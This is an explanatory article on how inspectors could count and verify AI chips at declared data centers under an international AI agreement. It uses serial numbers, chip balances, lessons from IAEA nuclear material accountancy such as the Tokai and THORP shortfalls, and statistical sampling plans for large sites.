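# Counting AI chips at declared data centers: inventory verification and chip accountancy

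## What there is to count: chips, racks, serial numbers and declarations

An AI chip inventory lists the AI chips in a data center in enough detail for an outsider to check the list against the machines. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built to train or run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA is the largest maker of them; Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU. Data center operators already keep equipment lists for their own use, but no international body collects or checks them. Researchers have proposed that one should if states ever agree to limit or monitor AI computing, because each state would want evidence that the others were complying. Inspectors would have to check whether the listed chips are present and whether the records account for every chip that has arrived or left.

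### Why an agreement would count chips

AI chips are easier to track than software or research ideas because they are expensive physical objects. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that the supply chain is narrow: a handful of companies design the chips used for frontier AI, and fewer than 20 facilities fabricate them. Counting data centers would work less well, because there are tens of thousands of them, only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onward. They acknowledge that AI chips are hard to distinguish from other computer hardware at a distance, so a chip that drops out of the records will probably be difficult to find again.

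A declared data center is one that its operator or government has reported to inspectors as holding AI chips and has opened to their visits. Negotiators would have to decide how small a site must be declared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft so far. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization that wants the development of superintelligence halted. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost roughly $30,000 each in 2025. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. With newer chips, it takes fewer to pass the threshold. By NVIDIA's figures for 16-bit arithmetic, four of its current Rubin GPUs have slightly more computing power than 16 H100s.

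### From the chip to the hall

A declaration must first define "chip". A GPU is a package of several pieces of silicon, some for calculation and some for memory. NVIDIA lists 12 NVIDIA and memory chips in one Rubin GPU and 1,296 in a full rack, which it also sells as containing 72 GPUs. Both 1,296 and 72 are therefore correct chip counts for the same rack. From here on, "chip" means the GPU package, which is the sensible unit for an inventory because it is what operators buy, install and replace.

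That rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is NVIDIA's current product for large AI sites. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reported in July that racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. Each board in the rack holds two GPUs and one ordinary processor (CPU). The best public description of the rest of the layout is for an earlier 72-GPU rack, the DGX GB200. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for that system, the rack holds 18 compute trays, which are flat drawers with four GPUs and two CPUs each, and nine switch trays that connect them. Each compute tray runs its own operating system, so it is a separate server. Liquid flows through metal cold plates attached to the GPUs, and the rack draws about 120 kilowatts.

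The other common form is the eight-GPU server, a box with its GPUs mounted on one baseboard. A current model from the server maker Supermicro is about 36 centimeters high and 95 centimeters deep. Supermicro (2025) offers a configuration with four of these servers in a rack, for a total of 32 chips. An inspector who assumed 72 chips per rack would estimate more than twice as many chips as a room of these racks holds.

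The hall is the top level of the hierarchy. NVIDIA's planning figure for a 100-megawatt site is 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 556 racks of 72 GPUs each.

| Level | 72-GPU rack | Eight-GPU server | Identifier | How an inspector reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 72 | 8 | Serial number and a software identifier | Label, with the machine open; software, with the machine on |
| Board | 36, with two chips each (Vera Rubin) | 1 baseboard | Serial number | As for the chip |
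| Tray or server | 18 compute trays (GB200) | 1 box | Serial number | Label on the casing; software |
| Rack | 1 | Shared by several servers | Chassis serial number or the operator's own label | Label, from the aisle; software in the 72-GPU rack |
| Hall | About 556 racks per 100 megawatts | Varies | Position on a floor plan | On foot |

### Reading the serial numbers

An inspector walking down an aisle can read labels on racks and exposed casings, but these labels don't prove that there are chips inside. For a GPU sold as a plug-in card, NVIDIA (2023) describes a printed serial number and bar code near the mounting bracket, which is easy to scan once the card is visible. Chips in a closed tray or server are harder to check. Someone has to stop the work running on them, slide out the tray and remove the cover, and in a liquid-cooled tray the cold plate still covers the chips. Newer designs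 make this faster. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported NVIDIA's claim that the cable-free trays of the Vera Rubin rack make assembly and service 18 times faster. Presumably these trays also make it quicker to remove chips between inspections.

The GPUs in a running server can be identified without opening it. NVIDIA supplies a command-line program, nvidia-smi, that prints the identity of every GPU in the server. The serial number it gives matches the one on the board's printed label, according to NVIDIA's manual. A second identifier, the UUID, belongs to the individual GPU and does not appear on any label. On rack-scale systems, the program can also print the serial number of the rack chassis and the GPU's position within it. Lenovo's *GPU problems*, a support page for the company's version of the GB300 rack, reproduces a March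 2026 readout for a GPU with serial number 1652725032738, in chassis 1822725187334, slot 26, compute tray 16. The rack's switch trays have their own serial numbers and can display the chassis number and their position, according to another NVIDIA manual. The cartridge of cables at the back also stores a serial number and a manufacturing date, according to NVIDIA (2025). Anyone faking a rack would have to keep all of these details consistent with one another.

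Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators manage the server over a separate network. It can often list GPU serial numbers without using the server's main operating system, though NVIDIA warns that some servers have no controller and that some controllers cannot read the numbers.

NVIDIA describes the serial number as globally unique in its manual, but elsewhere cautions that several GPUs on one board might share it. An inspector who counted distinct serial numbers could therefore record two chips as one, which is a good reason to list the UUID as well. Spare chips in a storeroom have no power, so an inspector can't read their identifiers electronically and has to rely on the label.

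Forgery is the larger worry, because a label can be moved to something else and the inspected party controls the computer that produces the software output. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and cryptographic attestation as confirmation. In attestation, a running chip proves its identity with a secret key built into it. This takes more time than checking serial numbers, and it works only if nobody has extracted the key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the chips of 2024 would have resisted attacks by the most capable states.

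### What a usable declaration contains

The register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would list the location, type and quantity of the chips in each cluster, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and the connections between them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that, before an export inspection visit, the company hand over an inventory list with serial numbers, a facility layout or rack map, and shipping and receiving logs. Combined, these records would form a table with one row for each chip.

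Each row needs the chip's serial number, UUID and exact model. Without the model, a site could replace new chips with old ones and keep the same total. The row also needs the building, hall, rack, tray and position in the tray, so that an inspector can find the chip. A hall number alone is of little use if the hall has 500 racks. The row should also name the chip's owner, because the company that runs a data center often houses equipment for others, and a sale can change the owner without moving the chip.

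In an honest list, errors are most likely in the status column, which records whether each chip is installed, spare, broken or in transit. If the list covered only working chips, the operator could explain any missing chip by saying it had broken. Scher and colleagues would remove that excuse by treating a broken chip as a working one until the inspectorate has certified its destruction. The whole list also needs a single date, and preferably an hour, because technicians move hardware every day and an inspector could not otherwise tell a false entry from an old one.

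### The chip balance

The declaration describes a stock at one moment. To follow the stock over time, accountants compare two figures. The book inventory is what the records imply should be present: the opening stock, plus recorded arrivals, minus recorded departures. The physical inventory is what people actually find when they count. The comparison of the two, for one site or country over one period, is the chip balance:

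opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing count = chips unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors do the same subtraction and call the result material unaccounted for. An invented example, for a site of about 100 megawatts over six months:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, January 1 | 40,000 |
| Arrivals (ten new racks) | + 720 |
| Departures (failed chips returned to the maker, chips sold) | − 400 |
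| Closing count, June 30 | − 40,290 |
| Chips unaccounted for | 30 |

The book inventory is 40,320 and the count falls 30 short. The operator needs to explain the shortfall, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing. A clerk may have forgotten to record a box of returned chips, the counters may have missed a shelf, or somebody may have taken the chips. The difference would be negative if the count had found 40,350 chips. In that case, 30 chips would have arrived without a record, which deserves just as much attention.

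A balance of zero doesn't rule out diversion, because an operator could send eight new chips to a secret site and replace them with eight unrecorded ones. Only a comparison of serial numbers exposes the swap. Inspectors need to look for listed chips on the floor to find any that are missing, and check chips on the floor against the list to find any that are undeclared. On a large site, they would do this for a random sample.

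The opening figure is a harder problem, because any error in it carries into every later balance. An operator who leaves 5,000 chips out of the first declaration and keeps them somewhere else can show a perfect balance for years. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that millions of relevant chips already existed and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tracked them centrally. Factory records could supply an independent starting point for new chips, but inspectors would have to piece one together for the existing stock from sales records, company reports and intelligence.

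### What a correct count cannot show

Even if the balance is zero and every serial number matches, inspectors still do not know what the chips have been computing. The same rack can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training as separate violations. A count does establish the maximum number of chip-hours available in a month, which is the total a data center would have to explain. Scher and Thiergart describe how one might account for enough of those hours that too few remain for a forbidden training run. Verifying that account takes other methods, such as re-running part of the declared work.

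A count at declared sites also can't show whether undeclared sites exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, learned this in Iraq, where it missed a clandestine weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the agency's early safeguards, which relied heavily on routine checks at individual facilities. The agency afterward began to assess each state as a whole, using a broad range of information.

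Scher and colleagues concede that a secret project on undeclared chips is a significant challenge for their draft. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Those estimates may become outdated as chips improve. By NVIDIA's 16-bit figures, about 34 Vera Rubin racks now provide as much computing power as 10,000 H100s and would take up about 6 percent of a 100-megawatt site. Since large sites can be detected by their size and power draw, the same amount of hidden computing becomes harder to find with each generation of chips.

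## Nuclear material accountancy and "material unaccounted for"

The subtraction behind the chip balance comes from nuclear safeguards, the reports and inspections through which the IAEA checks that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Inspectors have closed such balances for about half a century, and some have left tens or hundreds of kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. Those cases are the best evidence of how much a balance can prove and how long it takes to explain a shortfall.

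### How a state reports its nuclear material

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. The objective of safeguards under it is the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. Accountancy is the fundamental measure, and containment and surveillance (mainly seals and cameras) complement it. The state and its plant operators keep the accounts, and the IAEA checks them, partly with its own measurements.

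Operators keep a separate account for each material balance area, which is a plant, or part of one, where they can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of everything inside. Key measurement points are the places where the material is in a measurable form, such as an input tank, an output line or a storeroom. A state can ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step, and data center operators would probably want something similar.

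The state first sends an initial report on all the material the agreement covers, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, it sends inventory change reports, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which material arrived, left or changed. Each entry identifies the batch, the date and, where relevant, the areas that sent and received the material. The operator takes a physical inventory, usually once a year. The state then has 30 days to send a material balance report, which compares the book inventory with the physical one and lists every batch. Operators must keep their records for at least five years, and anyone correcting an entry must identify the original. If the state believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material, it must send a special report without delay.

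IAEA inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records and bring the book inventory up to the date of their visit. They carry out a physical inventory verification during or soon after the operator's stocktaking, checking the material itself against the operator's itemized list, usually by random sampling. They can also visit between inventories, sometimes without notice. Under the agreement, the IAEA is to state the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) in each area over the period and the limits of accuracy.

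### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The figure allows for manufacturing losses, so it is larger than the amount in the finished device. The glossary also gives an estimated conversion time, which is how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb components.

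The IAEA bases its deadlines on these estimates. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists the goals for detecting the loss of one significant quantity, which appear in the last column of the table.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
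| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA may allow itself more time in states where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear material exists. Some critics think the quantities themselves are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, which draws on earlier work at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calls for cutting the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kg.

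### Why a plutonium plant never balances exactly

MUF comes from the same subtraction as the chip balance, but operators obtain the four terms differently. A reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. Plutonium in solution can't be counted, so the operator measures the volume or weight of the liquid, measures the plutonium concentration in a sample and multiplies the two. Each step introduces some error. Some plutonium also sticks to the equipment or leaves with the waste, where it is particularly hard to measure.

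The IAEA calls places like this bulk handling facilities and expects their MUF to differ from zero even when nothing is missing. To judge whether a MUF is suspicious, it combines the uncertainties in the four terms into one standard deviation, written σMUF. A MUF within two or three standard deviations of zero is not usually statistically significant. The IAEA's benchmark for the uncertainty in a whole balance is 1 percent for a plutonium reprocessing plant, 0.2 percent for a uranium enrichment plant, and 25 percent for a separate waste store.

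For a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes one balance a year, a σMUF of 1 percent of throughput is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To limit false alarms to 5 percent of the years when nothing is missing, inspectors must set the alarm threshold at about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because the measured shortfall is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. To trigger the alarm with 95 percent probability, a loss must exceed the threshold by about another 1.65 standard deviations, for a total of about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

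If someone removed 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 percent, compared with 5 percent if nobody had taken anything. To detect a theft of that size reliably, the plant would have to reduce the uncertainty in its yearly balance from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent.

A thief at such a plant can take material without forging anything, let the shortfall appear in the accounts, and rely on everyone attributing it to measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. The alternative is diversion into D, the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors' own. In that case, the records falsely list the missing material as still in its container, and inspectors have to measure the container to find out.

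### Miller's critique and the IAEA's answers

Marvin Miller of MIT made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute. As Lyman recounts, Miller applied the 1 percent figure to Japan's planned Rokkasho plant, which would process 800 metric tons of spent fuel a year. With annual inventories, the smallest loss the IAEA could detect with 95 percent confidence was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by whether they met the detection goals, and safeguards at large plutonium plants did not.

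Alongside its official goal of 8 kg, the IAEA had already been using a relaxed standard based on what measurements at each plant could actually detect. The revised criteria of 1991 omitted the relaxed standard. Lyman notes that some people saw the omission as a tightening of the rules, but suspects it also hid an embarrassing number.

The main technical answer was near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator closes balances far more often than once a year. Hakkila, Markin and Mullen, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, described it as one way for large plants to meet the IAEA's timeliness goals. It helps because less plutonium passes through in a shorter period, so a 1 percent error amounts to fewer kilograms. For the plant above:

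| Balance closed | Plutonium processed | σMUF at 1 percent | Loss detected with 95 percent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

On these figures, a weekly balance would detect the removal of 8 kg at once, and Miller reached the same conclusion about weekly inventories. But the table is optimistic because it leaves out the uncertainty about how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes at the start and end of each week. Cleaning out a large plant and measuring everything takes about a week, so in practice the operator must leave the process running and measure or estimate what is inside.

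A slow theft is also much harder to catch. Eight kilograms spread over a year is about 154 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard deviation. Inspectors can add up the weekly results, but the year's total has a standard deviation of about 11 kg even if the errors are independent, so reliable detection begins near 37 kg. If an instrument has a constant bias, its errors do not average out, and adding up the results helps even less. Weekly balances at a 5 percent false-alarm rate would also produce two or three false alarms a year.

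The other answer was more surveillance. Cameras and seals make it harder to move plutonium without leaving evidence, so inspectors can rely less on the material balance. Automation complicates this because, as the IAEA Bulletin (1990) acknowledged, remote handling might make nuclear material less accessible for verification.

Lyman concluded in 2005 that little had improved, partly because the IAEA's 1 percent benchmark was unchanged. The benchmark was still 1 percent in 2022, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the IAEA set these benchmarks in the 1970s from operating experience and regularly updates a separate list of measurement standards. Lyman's evidence on Rokkasho is stronger. A large multinational effort produced the plant's safeguards system, yet he had seen no report claiming that it could meet the detection goals.

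### Tokai: 206 kilograms short

Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, began operating in 1977. In January 2003 the government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The government denied that anyone could have removed plutonium illicitly. The plant had extracted 6,890 kg in total, according to Dawn, so the shortfall was about 3 percent, or more than 25 significant quantities.

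The 206 kg was a shipper-receiver difference added up over 25 years, not MUF in the strict sense. A shipper-receiver difference is the gap between the amount a sender reports and the amount the recipient measures. Spent fuel arrives with only an estimate of its plutonium content, based on how the reactor used the fuel. The plant measures the plutonium after dissolving the fuel.

In April 2003 the science ministry attributed the discrepancy to a computational error and pointed to the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor makes, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). In the revised breakdown Lyman gives, about 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the metal tubes that held the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into americium, another element. This left 59 kg unexplained.

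About half of the missing plutonium had therefore gone into waste tanks. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any material and expected the corrected amounts to agree with its own data. The IAEA had agreed with Japan on sampling the waste tanks only in 1996, 19 years after the plant opened.

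Mismeasurement is a much more likely explanation than theft, but the accounts can't rule out theft completely. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the revised figures so precisely, because plutonium in waste and in fuel tubes is hard to measure. The remaining 59 kg is less than 1 percent of the plutonium involved, a respectable result for a reprocessing plant, but it still amounts to seven significant quantities.

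A separate plutonium fuel plant in the same village had a discrepancy of about 69 kg by 1994. Its operator believed that plutonium powder had stuck to the inside of the sealed gloveboxes where staff handled it. Measurements of this residue had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, too much to rule out the loss of 8 kg. The IAEA asked the operator to cut open the boxes, and the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public. The operator then spent about $100 million to remove, clean and replace equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the discrepancy was below 10 kg.

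### THORP: a leak that the accounts revealed

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, England, lost track of plutonium because a pipe broke. The pipe carried dissolved fuel to one of two accountancy tanks, where the plant first measured incoming plutonium. On April 20, 2005, a camera inspection found the liquid on the floor of a sealed cell after the pipe had been leaking for at least eight months, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005).

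About 83,000 liters of liquid had escaped. Britain's Health and Safety Executive estimated that it contained 22 metric tons of uranium and around 160 kg of plutonium, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. Lyman, writing soon after the leak, gave 19 metric tons and 190 kg. The Executive's estimate is probably better, and its plutonium figure equals 20 significant quantities. All of the liquid had stayed inside the steel-lined concrete cell, and the operator recovered it.

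The accounts exposed the leak, while several safety instruments were malfunctioning and operators had failed to monitor others. According to Lyman, the first sign of trouble came in March 2005, when the plant's safeguards department noticed an abnormal shipper-receiver difference. Confirming the cause took another month. The eight-month delay was much longer than either of the IAEA's detection goals for plutonium, and stolen material would not have remained on the plant floor for inspectors to find.

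In 2001, officials from the operator, BNFL, and from Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as fully operational. After the leak, BNFL's own review found that the accounting system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time. Lyman concludes that the earlier claim was a bluff. Alternatively, the frequent balances may have covered only the process after the accountancy tank. They would then have missed a leak before the tank, however often they were done, because the lost plutonium had never entered those accounts.

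Chips could disappear in the same way. If someone takes a crate between the delivery truck and the receiving desk, the data center's records still balance because the site never recorded the crate. Inspectors would have to compare the site's records with the supplier's to find the gap. Chips should therefore be counted as close to the door as possible.

Large discrepancies can also become routine, because inspectors who expect discrepancies can't treat each one as an emergency. Two months before the discovery at THORP, the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium* reported that Sellafield's latest accounts were short by nearly 30 kg. The U.K. Atomic Energy Authority called the figure "within international standards" and said there was no evidence of a real loss. The Authority may well have been right, but the shortfall was more than three significant quantities.

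### Chips are items

Nuclear accountants distinguish bulk material from items, which are separate objects that stay intact and can be identified and counted by inspectors. Most reactors and fuel stores hold items, usually fuel assemblies. A data center is much more like a fuel store than a reprocessing plant. In an area that contains only items, the IAEA holds that MUF should be zero and that any other figure indicates a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake. It does not apply the statistical test based on σMUF to these areas.

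This removes most of Miller's objection. Chips can be counted individually rather than measured to within 1 percent, as a tank of solution would be. If every chip has a serial number and someone reads them all correctly, the count is exact, and one missing chip shows up as clearly in a stock of 40,000 as in a stock of 40. Inspectors may still check only a sample to save time, which introduces uncertainty, but they can reduce it by checking more chips.

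Much of the reporting system transfers easily. A data center could be one balance area, with the loading dock, the spare-parts store and the repair bench as its measurement points. The state would file an initial report, monthly changes and a balance after each stocktaking, and inspectors would check all three against the operator's own records. Discrepancies should also be easier to explain than the one at Tokai, where nobody could identify the particular 59 kg that was missing. If a chip balance is 30 short, investigators can identify the missing chips by serial number and look up when each one arrived, who last handled it and whether it has turned up somewhere else.

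Three sources of discrepancy remain. The first is clerical error, such as a miscopied number. σMUF does not cover it, because the IAEA's estimates of measurement error exclude such mistakes. The number of clerical errors depends more on how many chips move than on how many the site holds. The hypothetical site in the earlier balance had 720 arrivals and 400 departures in six months. If clerks recorded one movement in 100 wrongly, about 11 entries would need correcting. A site with more repairs would have more errors, because a chip sent out for repair is usually replaced by one with a different number.

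Timing can also cause discrepancies. Under the nuclear deadlines, a state could wait until August 30 to report a July 1 delivery. If inspectors arrived in between and used only the state's reports, ten new racks would appear as 720 undeclared chips. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by updating the book inventory from the plant's records on the day of the inspection. Chip inspectors could do the same if the operator logged every movement promptly or stopped moving hardware during the count.

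False identity is the most serious of the three. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site during an inspection. The equivalents for chips are an empty casing with a genuine label and a rack brought in from another site the night before an inspection. Comparing serial numbers exposes a borrowed chip unless someone has also changed its label and its software readout. Counting several sites on the same day would make borrowing harder. Nuclear inspectors can detect dummy fuel assemblies by measuring radiation, which an empty assembly can't produce. The closest equivalents for a chip are attestation and a calculation that only the declared chip model could finish in the time allowed.

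### Where the comparison misleads

Chip accountancy should not copy the nuclear system's tolerance for discrepancies, which exists because bulk material cannot be measured exactly. Operators of large chip fleets might reasonably ask for an allowance for lost hardware, as shops do for missing stock. But an allowance of 0.1 percent at a site with 40,000 chips would excuse 40 missing chips, enough to fill five eight-chip servers, in every balance period. Operators could hide diversion in that allowance, as can happen with MUF, even though chips can be counted exactly. A better rule would set no acceptable number of missing chips and give the operator a fixed time to explain each one.

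Even then, a dishonest operator could bring the balance to zero by recording stolen chips as scrapped. The IAEA calls unverified entries of this kind, such as discards and losses, "MUF tuners". Without measurement error, false entries become the main way to hide a diversion, so inspectors should spend more of their effort checking departures than a nuclear inspector would at a bulk plant.

Chips also have no natural significant quantity. The figure of eight kilograms for plutonium is debatable, but it is based on how much material a bomb needs, which changes slowly. The number of chips that matters depends on what an agreement forbids and how powerful the chips are. One Rubin GPU does the work of about four H100s, so the figure for chips would have to be in units of computing power. Negotiators would probably have to lower it as training methods became more efficient.

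Detection deadlines would also need a different basis. Diverted plutonium must go through chemical processing and metalworking before it can be used in a weapon, and the IAEA's detection goals reflect how long that takes. Diverted chips need only power, cooling and a network, but they must then run long enough to produce something useful. A forbidden training run needing 10 million chip-hours would take about six weeks on 10,000 chips and more than a year on 1,000. Inspectors would therefore need to detect a large diversion much sooner than a small one, whereas the IAEA has a fixed deadline for each type of material.

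Plutonium always emits radiation, and processing it can leave traces that inspectors detect by swabbing surfaces, but a chip switched off in an unlisted warehouse gives no comparable signal.

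## How many items to check: IAEA sampling applied to a 100,000-chip site

Identifying every chip at a large site would take far too long. At a hypothetical site with 100,000 chips in 1,389 racks of 72, an inspector who needed ten minutes to open a tray, identify one chip and close the tray would take almost 17,000 hours to check them all. The operator's software could list every serial number much faster, but the operator controls it. Inspectors therefore need to know how many chips they must check themselves before they can trust the rest of the list. The IAEA has a formula for this, which it uses for fuel assemblies, drums and other separate items.

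### How inspectors verify a fuel store

Working from the operator's itemized list, inspectors at a fuel store count the items, check their identification numbers, and measure a random sample to see whether the items contain what the operator declared. The IAEA calls a falsified item a gross defect if all or most of the material is missing, a partial defect if some fraction is missing, and a bias defect if only a little is missing.

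Smaller defects take longer to find. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) compares three instruments for checking spent fuel assemblies, which are bundles of fuel rods, or pins, under water. Spent assemblies give off a glow that inspectors can see from above the pond. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for chips.

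| Instrument | Time per assembly | Falsified assembly it recognizes | Equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing device for the glow | 3 seconds | All pins removed | Looking at a rack from the aisle |
| Digital camera for the glow | 1–2 minutes | At least 30 percent of pins removed | Reading serial numbers through software |
| Gamma-ray scanner | 7 minutes | One pin removed | Opening the tray and testing the chip |

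In Krieger and colleagues' main example, a pond holds 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium. Someone who wants 8 kg could take four whole assemblies, leaving a few obviously false items, or one pin from each of 384 assemblies, leaving many false items that only the scanner can detect. To detect any such strategy with 90 percent probability, inspectors would need 172 checks with the viewing device, 543 with the camera and 379 with the scanner. These measurements would take an experienced inspector 53 hours, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic.

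Inspectors can miss a theft even if they look at every item with the fastest instrument. In a second pond of 2,000 assemblies, they use the viewing device on 1,980 and the scanner on 20. Their chance of catching a thief who leaves one pin in each falsified assembly is about 3 percent. Walking past every rack in a data center has the same weakness if the operator has left convincing casings in place.

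After verifying a store, inspectors can seal it or leave cameras running so that they don't have to measure everything again at the next visit. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. For example, if a reactor core has stayed under seal since the last inventory, inspectors don't have to verify its contents until the operator next opens it.

### The chance of drawing a missing chip

Suppose the list contains N chips, of which d are missing or false, and inspectors check n chips at random without checking any chip twice. The first missing chip escapes the sample with probability (N − n)/N, because N − n of the N chips on the list are outside the sample. If it escapes, the second missing chip escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance that they all escape is:

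(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

The detection probability is one minus this product. With ten chips, two of them missing, and three checks, the chance that no check falls on a missing chip is 7/10 × 6/9, or 47 percent, so the detection probability is 53 percent.

The IAEA approximates the product by treating every factor as equal to the first, which gives (1 − n/N)^d. If β is the chance of missing them all that inspectors are willing to accept, the number of checks is:

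n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up

The later factors are slightly smaller than the first, so the approximation errs on the safe side and calls for a few checks too many. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the excess is at most three items in all cases relevant to safeguards. For the 100,000-chip site, the formula gives:

| Chips missing | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 95% detection |
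|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 691 | 2,277 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 6,697 | 20,568 | 25,887 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 90,000 | 95,000 |

The IAEA commonly works with detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 percent, so 95 percent is stricter than its usual standard. At ten minutes each, 300 checks would take 50 hours, about as long as the measurements in the fuel pond, but several teams could share the work. Sampling is much less useful for detecting small losses. To be 95 percent sure of finding a single missing chip, inspectors would have to check almost every chip at the site.

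For a given detection probability, the number of checks depends mainly on the fraction of chips missing. About 300 checks will detect a 1 percent loss at a site of almost any size. The same theft is therefore harder to find at a larger site. A theft of 1,000 chips is a 1 percent loss at a 100,000-chip site but only a 0.1 percent loss at a million-chip site, where detecting it would take about 3,000 checks.

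A clean sample is also weak evidence against losses smaller than the one it was designed to detect. If 300 checks find no missing chips, a loss of 1,000 chips is unlikely, but those checks would miss a loss of 100 chips about three times in four.

Inspectors can spread the checks over several visits. If 1,000 chips were missing all year, four visits that each checked a new random sample of 70 chips would have about a 94 percent chance of detecting the loss. This takes roughly as many checks as a single visit with a 95 percent chance, and inspectors might discover the theft months earlier.

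### How many missing chips matter

For nuclear material, inspectors calculate d by dividing the significant quantity by the average amount of material per item and rounding up. Chips have no agreed significant quantity, so negotiators would have to start with the computation they want to prevent.

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10^25 operations or more. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 4 × 10^14 at 40 percent utilization, a plausible rate for a large training run. A thousand H100s would need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 290 days, to complete the smallest forbidden run. A hundred would need about eight years, by which time the chips would be badly outdated. For this rule, 1,000 H100s is a reasonable quantity to detect, and 300 checks would be enough.

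With 10,000 H100s, the run would take 29 days and could finish before a quarterly inspection, but 30 checks are enough to detect a loss that large with 95 percent probability. A sensible schedule might therefore combine short visits every week or two, with about 30 checks each, and a larger count once or twice a year.

The number of checks depends on the rule and the type of chip. If the limit were 10^24 operations, 100 H100s could reach it in 290 days, and inspectors would need 2,952 checks to detect the loss of that many. If the site held Rubin GPUs, each equivalent to about four H100s, 250 missing chips would be enough for the original run, and detecting their loss would take 1,192 checks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its size threshold at 16 H100s, and detecting the loss of that many chips would take about 17,000 checks.

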